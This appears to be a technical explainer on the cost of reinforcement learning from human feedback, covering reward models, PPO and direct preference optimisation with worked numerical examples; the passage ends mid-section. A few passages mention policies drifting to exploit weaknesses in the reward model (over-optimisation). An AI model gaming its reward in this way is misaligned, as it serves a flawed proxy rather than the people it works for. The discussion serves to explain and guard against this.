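# Reducing the cost of each iteration in reinforcement learning from human feedback

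## What one round of training on human preferences costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score any response numerically. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT soon after. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models that followed.

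The procedure takes a lot of computation because one optimisation is nested inside another. For each new reward model, developers must find the best policy. (The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.) Doing this well takes a great many updates to a very large network, and developers may repeat the whole cycle for several rounds. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to replace the long computation with a formula, an approximation or a single small step.

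Developers have quickly increased the processor time they use for reinforcement learning relative to pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports a ratio of about 5% for DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, and more than 170% for Beam, from October 2026. Much of this newer training draws its rewards from automatic checks on mathematics, code and other tasks, without human preferences, but it runs the same loop of sampling, scoring and updating.

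### From comparisons to a reward model

A round starts with prompts and two or more responses to each, usually from the current policy. An annotator reads a pair and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from the public PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct text for a model to imitate.

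To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the reward. If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the model predicts that people choose C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time.

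In practice the rewards are unknown and the choices are the data. The developer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that lost. With the rewards above, a vote for C over A adds only 0.127 to the loss, and a vote for A over C adds 2.127. The fit therefore moves most in response to choices that the current scores make surprising. The reward model itself is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and Lambert notes that developers most often pass over the comparisons just once, to avoid overfitting.

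Fitting a reward model to human comparisons has two limits that carry over to everything built on it. First, comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. This is harmless because the best policy also depends only on differences. Second, and more seriously, one number per response cannot represent circular preferences or two groups of annotators who want opposite things, so the fitted reward only approximates human judgement and has errors of its own.

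### The objective and its exact solution

Because of those errors, developers do not simply tell the policy to maximise reward. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy under that instruction may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The standard objective therefore has a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

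$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over responses that the policy $\pi$ produces, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

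This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The expression inside the logarithm looks like the one in a KL divergence, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum repairs that. Call the sum $Z(x)$, the normalising constant, and the resulting distribution $\pi^*$:

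$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is negative unless $\pi = \pi^*$, when it is zero. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, its score is $\beta \log Z(x)$, and any other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. The probabilities under $\pi^*$ are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential in the reward and then rescaled to sum to one.

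For the three-response example, let the reference policy give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and set $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z ≈ 2.793 | 1 |

The optimal policy has a mean reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323 from the reference, so it scores 1.027, which equals $\log 2.793$. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.7. Always answering C gives the full reward of 2, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.2) = 1.609$, so it scores only 0.391. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces the penalty for diverging from the reference and shifts the optimum to about (0.037, 0.163, 0.801).

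The whole calculation can be done by hand for three responses, but it is infeasible for real text because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows $10^{500}$ different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each term of the sum requires running both the reference policy and the reward model. Sampling can estimate $Z(x)$, since it equals the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference policy. But when $\beta$ is small, a few rare, high-reward responses account for nearly all of that average, and a modest sample can miss them.

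Even knowing $Z(x)$ would not be enough to generate text from $\pi^*$. A language model writes one token at a time, and the correct probability of the next token under $\pi^*$ depends on a sum over all the ways the text could continue. The formula gives the relative probability of two finished responses but not a model that can write them, so developers train a network to approximate $\pi^*$.

### One step of PPO

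Early RLHF systems did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has been the usual point of comparison since. PPO samples responses from the current policy, measures which did better than expected, makes those somewhat more likely, and repeats, without ever computing $Z(x)$.

PPO uses four models. Training updates the policy and a value model, which predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the response will bring. The reward model and the reference policy stay frozen. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a system for scheduling this kind of training across many processors, breaks one PPO step into six runs of these models. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, the reference policy supplies the token probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value model makes its predictions. The last two runs update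 the policy and the value model.

After scoring and before updating, the training algorithm computes advantages, which takes little compute. An advantage is how much an outcome's reward, minus the KL penalty, exceeds the value model's prediction. A reward of 1 is better than expected on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0, and worse than expected where it usually gets 2. Subtracting the prediction removes this source of noise without changing the average direction of the update.

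The update itself has a safety device. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let $A$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. At the first gradient step on a batch, $\rho$ is 1 everywhere. Later steps push it up for tokens with a positive advantage and down for the others. Once a token has moved past the edge of the range in the desired direction, its term goes flat and contributes no further gradient. This lets developers take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, with less risk that the policy runs away on data that no longer reflect its behaviour.

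The toy example shows how slow this is, even with only three possible responses and no sampling noise. Under the reference policy, the mean reward is 0.7, so response C has an advantage of 1.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the incentive to raise C's probability disappears once it reaches 0.24, but the target is 0.529. If each batch multiplies C's probability by about 1.2, the policy needs six batches to reach the target.

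*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example for a chat model with 70 billion parameters. Each PPO step samples 128 responses, then passes over them four times in groups of 16, for a total of 32 gradient steps. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common, so the number varies a good deal between developers.

### Where the time and memory go

A PPO step uses forward passes, which run text through a network to get its output, and backward passes, which work out how each parameter should change. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on a response takes roughly as much as three forward passes. Generating a response takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over it, provided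 the system stores intermediate results during generation.

Memory follows a similar pattern. A frozen model needs one stored number per parameter. With the usual optimiser, Adam, a model in training needs four: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. The table gives work in forward passes per response, and assumes that all four networks are the same size and that the update passes over the batch once.

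| Model | Generating | Scoring | Updating | Stored numbers per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | | 3 | 4 |
| Value model | | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reward model | | 1 | | 1 |
| Reference policy | | 1 | | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The value model accounts for 40% of both the computation and the stored numbers, which is why methods that remove it are appealing. The two trained models also need memory to hold each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. The frozen models are easier to accommodate because developers can compress them or move them to other machines.

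By this count, generation is a tenth of the work, or 1/28 with four passes over the batch. Yet it takes 60% of the time in the worked example for the 70-billion-parameter model, because a model must finish each token before it can start the next. Scoring and updating process all the tokens of a finished response together, which suits modern processors. Generation runs through the whole network once per token, and *SortedRL* (2026) attributes its slowness mainly to memory bandwidth, because the processor has to keep reloading the model's weights and stored results.

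Generating many responses in parallel speeds up the work, but the gain shrinks as the short responses finish. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,453 tokens per second on a unit with 24 responses in progress and 103 on a unit with one response left. In the million real conversations the paper examined, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had 1,373 or more, so expensive hardware tends to be underused at the end of a batch while a few long responses finish.

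Generation's measured share of the total rises with response length. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 training steps and found 49% on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with long chains of reasoning. They also cite earlier figures, mostly from training reasoning models, of roughly 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%. Wang and colleagues found more than 68.4% for RLHF specifically. For preference training on chat-length answers, half to two thirds is a reasonable working estimate.

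If generation takes 58% of a step's time, eliminating everything else speeds up the step by a factor of 1.7 at most, and eliminating generation alone speeds it up by 2.4 at most. Generation time also grows with the number of responses. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports a roughly linear relation for a small model once the batch passes a certain size. A method that spends less time on updates by sampling more responses can easily lose the time it saved to the extra generation.

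Better engineering can reduce the time each step takes without changing the algorithm. For example, scoring can begin on finished responses while longer ones are still being generated. Besta and colleagues' scheduling system cut the time per PPO step by a median factor of 1.49, and by up to 2.48, compared with verl, a widely used training framework. An approximate method should beat an efficient PPO implementation like this one, since beating a naive one is weak evidence that the approximation is useful.

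Refitting the reward model takes a smaller share of the compute in a single round. It uses existing texts, so it requires no generation, and training on each comparison means training on two responses, which takes about as much compute as six forward passes. InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. The compute grows if the developer refits on all past comparisons in every round. Annotation separately adds wages and waiting time, which changes to the policy update reduce only if they lead to fewer rounds or fewer comparisons per round.

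### Cheap iterations and total cost

Three loops sit inside one another here. A round is one cycle of collecting comparisons, updating the reward model and updating the policy. Within a round come many PPO steps, each with a fresh batch of responses. Within a PPO step come one or more gradient steps, each a single change to the parameters. With $R$ rounds, $K$ PPO steps per round and $m$ gradient steps per PPO step, the total is

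$$C = R\,\Big[C_{\text{labels}} + C_{\text{refit}} + K\,\big(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{score}} + m\, C_{\text{grad}}\big)\Big]$$

InstructGPT's policy training used 31,000 prompts. At 128 responses per PPO step and one response per prompt, a single pass over them takes about 242 PPO steps. With 32 gradient steps per PPO step, one round takes about 7,750 gradient steps. Long runs take many more steps, and Lambert mentions thousands or millions of batches in *Reinforcement Learning*, the online version of a textbook chapter.

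The factors in this formula are not independent. Raising $m$ reuses each batch more and so reduces how many responses must be generated, but the responses grow stale as the policy changes, and clipping removes more of the gradient. Cutting $K$ leaves the policy short of the optimum for the current reward model, so the next round's comparisons use responses from a worse policy. This shortfall may or may not matter, because the reward model is an approximation and a policy that matches $\pi^*$ exactly would also fit the reward model's errors.

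Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of reaching a given level of quality. Their formula adds up the time spent on each iteration, and the number of iterations depends on the method. Suppose the full procedure takes 10 units of time per iteration and reaches the target in 100 iterations, for a total of 1,000. A shortcut that takes 4 units per iteration but needs 300 iterations takes 1,200. Cutting the time per iteration by a factor of 2.5 reduces the total only if the number of iterations grows by a smaller factor. If the approximation is biased, so that the policy settles below the target, more iterations will not get it there.

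Published results seldom show measured gains in both speed and learning. Of the 80 methods for more efficient training that Gholipour and colleagues compared, 12 had measured gains in both, 50 in speed alone, and 17 in learning alone.

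## Direct preference optimisation: replacing the inner loop with a formula

The exact solution of the RLHF objective looks unusable for real text because of its normalising constant $Z(x)$. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged this solution. Developers normally start from a reward and look for the best policy, but the rearranged solution gives the reward for which a given policy would be best. In that form $Z(x)$ drops out, and developers can fit a policy to human comparisons with the same loss that otherwise trains a reward model.

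Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the inner problem with ordinary supervised training. In theory it produces the same policy as RLHF. But the theory assumes that the comparisons cover all the relevant responses and that the network can represent any policy, and neither assumption fully holds for real language models.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

Let $u^*(x,y) = \pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the ratio of a response's optimal probability to its reference probability. In the exact solution this ratio equals $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms, multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ratio:

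$$r(x,y) = \beta \log u^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-response example, with $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of the ratio is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Adding $\log Z = 1.027$ to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the subtraction removes the shared term:

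$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log u^*(x,y_1) - \beta \log u^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

For B against A, the difference is −0.027 − (−1.027) = 1, so the formula predicts that people choose B 73% of the time, the same percentage as we get from the rewards.

Nobody has the optimal policy, of course. But the equation turns any candidate policy into a set of predictions about human choices, and a developer can search for the policy whose predictions fit best. A trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of $\pi^*$, and each response then has an implied reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. The search means minimising the average of

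$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implied reward in place of the reward model's score. After the fit, no separate policy optimisation is needed, because the fitted network is already the optimal policy for the rewards it implies.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written in this form after a constant shift for each prompt, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability and the trained policy can be any distribution. The shift is harmless because only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter, and exactly one shift per prompt makes $Z(x)$ equal to one. In the example, it turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

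### What a gradient step does

For one comparison, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\Big]$$

A gradient step moves against this direction, so it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(\cdot)$, makes the step larger when the implied reward is higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

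Before training, the policy equals the reference, so every implied reward is zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. At the optimum of the three-response example, a vote for C over A has a weight of 0.119 and a vote for A over C has a weight of 0.881. Since 88.1% of the votes go to C, the share of votes multiplied by their weight is about 0.105 in each direction, so the two pulls cancel and the policy stops changing.

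That balance exists only when annotators disagree about the same pair. Most real datasets have one vote per pair, and the loss on a single vote keeps falling as the gap in implied reward between the two responses grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, the gap is kept finite by a low learning rate, a short training run and parameters shared between responses, none of which is part of the derivation.

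### Which costs disappear

DPO trains on a fixed set of texts, so it generates nothing during training. Each response requires one forward pass through the reference policy and a policy update, which takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A comparison has two responses, so it takes the equivalent of about eight forward passes, while fitting a reward model of the same size takes about six. For the same number of epochs, all of DPO's policy training therefore takes about a third more computation than a PPO user needs for the reward model alone.

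| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generation during training | At every PPO step | None |
| Reward model | Fitted first, then kept in memory | None |
| Value model | Trained alongside the policy | None |
| Reference policy | Run on every new response | Run once on each text in the dataset |
| Stored numbers per parameter | 10 | 5, or 4 with reference probabilities computed in advance |

DPO still requires developers to generate responses once and have annotators compare them. Developers must also still choose $\beta$, and trying each value requires a new training run. DPO can learn only from prompts that have comparisons, whereas PPO can train on any number of prompts without human labels because the reward model scores the policy's responses.

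### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task in which they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the continuation was. The researchers generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, formed all six pairs and marked the higher-scoring continuation in each pair as preferred. Over a range of penalty strengths, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have stopped short of the best policy it could have reached.

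The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature. This gap is weak evidence, because GPT-4's choices changed with the wording of its prompt. In direct comparisons with PPO, DPO won 47% of the time with a prompt to choose the better summary and 54% with an added instruction to favour concision. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

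For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO matched or beat a method that draws 128 responses for each prompt and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. They had no working PPO model for comparison, because a publicly available one did no better than the base Pythia model with any prompt or temperature they tried.

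The experiments showed that DPO could compete with the PPO implementations of 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They could not show that the two methods produce the same policy, and later work found several reasons why they may not.

### Responses missing from the data

Suppose that in the three-response example annotators compare only A and B, and nobody ever sees C. They choose B 73% of the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when the implied rewards of B and A differ by 1:

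$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} \times e^{1} \approx 1.63$$

These odds are correct, but C's probability does not appear in the loss, so all the policies in this table fit the data equally well. The last column gives each policy's score on the RLHF objective, computed using C's true reward of 2.

| A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | 0.620 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
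| 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.03 |
| 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.45 |

If each response had its own parameter, training would not change C's parameter and would end at the policy in the second row. In a language model all responses share parameters, so an update meant for A and B also moves C, and the comparisons do not control the direction. If C were a terrible answer, the policy in the last row would be very bad even though its training loss is perfect.

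The table also helps explain why the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response often fall during DPO training. On the way to the best policy, A falls from 0.5 to 0.179 and B, the preferred response, falls from 0.3 to 0.292, because the best policy gives more probability to C. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this behaviour is desirable when the network generalises well enough to find good responses outside the data. Otherwise, the probability can go to bad ones.

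A separate reward model has no data on C either, but RLHF has two safeguards. Developers can limit the range of the scores, and policy training measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. If scores are limited to between 0 and 2, and the reward model correctly scores A at 0 and B at 1, the exact RLHF policy gives C a probability between 0.132 and 0.529, however badly the reward model misjudges C.

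Song and colleagues prove that DPO can guarantee a good policy only under *global coverage*, a limit on the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ that holds for every policy and every response. For RLHF, it is enough that the limit holds for policies within some KL distance of the reference. Global coverage is impractical for text. With $10^{500}$ possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, and a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of at least $10^{500}$. The condition for RLHF is weaker but not guaranteed to hold, since a policy with a modest KL divergence can have a very large ratio on a rare response.

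These are worst-case results, and later papers question how often the worst case arises. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that Song and colleagues present a bad policy that fits the data almost perfectly, but do not show that DPO training would ever arrive at it.

Song and colleagues also propose a fix, called HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the current policy. These responses need no human labels or reward model. In their tests on Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also beat DPO on general chat benchmarks. However, HyPO requires the policy to generate text during training, which DPO avoids.

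### A network that cannot represent the optimal policy

More data would fix poor coverage but not misspecification, where no setting of the network's parameters produces the optimal policy. The DPO derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implied rewards are only a small subset of all possible reward functions.

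Gopalan and colleagues describe what DPO does when the true reward lies outside that slice. It picks the implied reward $\hat r$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*} \,\|\, P_{\hat r}\big)$$

where $P_{r^*}$ and $P_{\hat r}$ are the choice probabilities under the true and the implied reward, and $n_{\text{pair}}$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. If some implied reward fits every pair, the counts are irrelevant. If none does, the most frequent pairs decide where the errors fall.

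Their example has three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Its implied rewards are therefore $(\beta\theta, -\beta\theta, 0)$ up to a constant, and it can raise the probability of $a_1$ only by lowering that of $a_2$. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. People prefer $a_1$ by a reward gap of 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta = 1$. This fits the common pair perfectly but lowers the probability of $a_2$, the best response. The table shows the result for $\beta = 1$.

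| Training | θ | Probabilities of $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs $a_1$ and $a_3$ | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs $a_1$ and $a_2$ | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | −0.99 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

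With the unlucky mix of pairs, DPO reverses the order of the two best responses and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. The calculation assumes unlimited votes on the pairs, so sampling noise is not the cause. Poor coverage is not the cause either, because every response has a reference probability of a third and global coverage therefore holds with a constant of 3. RLHF with an accurate reward cannot do worse than the reference, because it maximises the objective over the available policies.

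The reversal requires a dataset in which some pairs are more common than others. Drawing both responses from the uniform reference policy would make all pairs equally common, and DPO would then improve on the reference, though by much less than RLHF. Public preference datasets mix sources and are rarely that balanced, but we cannot infer from this example alone how often real training comes close to a reversal.

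Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, starts from what RLHF does with a limited network. When $\beta$ is large the policy stays near the reference, and the RLHF solution is approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta} F^{-1} A\, r^*$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the reference policy's parameters. Each column of $A$ is the gradient of one response's log-probability, multiplied by that response's probability under the reference policy, and $F$ measures how strongly changes in the parameters alter the policy. A change $\delta$ in the rewards has no effect on the solution if $A\delta = 0$. AuxDPO therefore adds such a $\delta$ to the implied rewards and trains it together with $\theta$, so that $\delta$ can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express.

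In the example, $A\delta = 0$ means that $a_1$ and $a_2$ receive the same adjustment. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which goes into $\delta$. AuxDPO finds $\theta = -0.5$ for any mix of pairs that links all three responses. At $\beta = 1$ this is only about halfway to the RLHF solution, but the two solutions agree when $\beta$ is large. For a real model, AuxDPO adds two variables per comparison and a penalty that keeps $A\delta$ near zero within each batch. The penalty requires gradients through the reference policy, which DPO does not need.

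AuxDPO's measured gains over DPO are large when the training data differ from the test data. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4% for the base model to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Two other DPO variants, IPO and DPOP, reached 31.7% and 32.6%. When the training questions came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap narrowed, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. AuxDPO's advantage was also greater when the researchers trained only a small part of the network, as expected if misspecification is the cause. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO in one test of a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The experiments include no RLHF run, so they do not show how far AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF.

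### When RLHF is better and when DPO is

RLHF also has a misspecification problem, because its reward model is a limited network too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the limits of the networks matter. It evaluates each policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

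| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the optimal policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises the policy for the wrong reward, while DPO, which trains no separate reward model, reaches the true optimum. If only the policy network is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent, but DPO may not, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. If both are too limited, the result depends on which can better represent the true reward. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well, and a version of DPO that collects comparisons on fresh responses can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO. When only the policy is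 too limited, DPO may still do worse than RLHF even with fresh responses.

Which of these cases is typical depends on the size of each model and the difficulty of its task. Reward models are often much smaller than policies (InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy 175 billion), which would seem to favour DPO. But scoring a finished text is easier than choosing each token according to the rewards of all the ways the text could continue, so a network of a given size is more likely to be adequate as a reward model than as an optimal policy.

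Shi and colleagues tested the scheme on GPT-2-large with a dataset about safe answers, using another trained model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weak policy, and the version of DPO that uses fresh responses did better with the weak reward model. When both were weak, DPO did better because the reward model was the weaker of the two. They ran three random seeds on a small, old model, but also cite larger studies on Llama and Tulu 2 models in which RLHF did better when it had a good reward signal.

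In the 2023 sentiment experiment, DPO beat PPO even when PPO used the true reward. They also attribute DPO's win there to a weak reward model in RLHF, but that is at most half of the explanation.

### How many comparisons each method needs

Real datasets are finite, and this raises a separate question about how fast the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, answer it for simple models in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and the log-probabilities of the policy depend in the same way on $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and a term in $\beta$ that both methods share, the shortfall in reward is of order

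$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

DPO's error starts higher than RLHF's, especially when $\beta$ is small, but falls faster with more data. If the reward and the policy each have 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$, the two error expressions are equal at 100,000 comparisons, and RLHF has the smaller error below that. A larger $\beta$ reduces DPO's estimation error but holds the policy closer to the reference. With the $\beta$ that best balances these effects, DPO's error is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and which method has the smaller error then depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features.

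In the same analysis, DPO can do better when the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. RLHF then keeps a fixed error that no amount of data removes, while DPO's corresponding error shrinks to zero if the developer lowers $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the policy can still represent the optimum. However, according to the convergence bounds of Nika and colleagues, gradient descent on DPO's loss needs about $1/\beta$ times as many steps as fitting the reward model to reduce the error by the same factor, or about ten times as many at $\beta = 0.1$.

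Shi and colleagues found a gap even where reward and policy have the same number of features, $d$, and both can represent the truth. Their task is to write two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features. This sparsity lets a reward model reach a squared error on the order of $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error stays on the order of $d/n$ or more. DPO doesn't get the same benefit because the optimal probability of the first token also depends on what may follow it, and therefore on the reference policy, so the target can be complicated even when the reward is simple. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need about 14 times as much data, ignoring constant factors.

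The $k \log d/n$ rate holds for an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which in general requires a great deal of computation. For the practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. They prove DPO's lower limit for datasets with at least about $d^2$ comparisons, where $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$, so they do not prove that the practical method beats DPO. Real rewards may also be less sparse than the example. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for a good reward model. With 4,096 features, $k \log d$ would then be 35% to 62% of $d$, an improvement of less than threefold.

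Shi and colleagues trained the same starting model once with DPO and once as a reward model, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward did.

### A stronger penalty against over-optimisation

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the fitted reward, which tend to be larger when there are few comparisons. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty is too weak, because the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. With $R = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 485 million.

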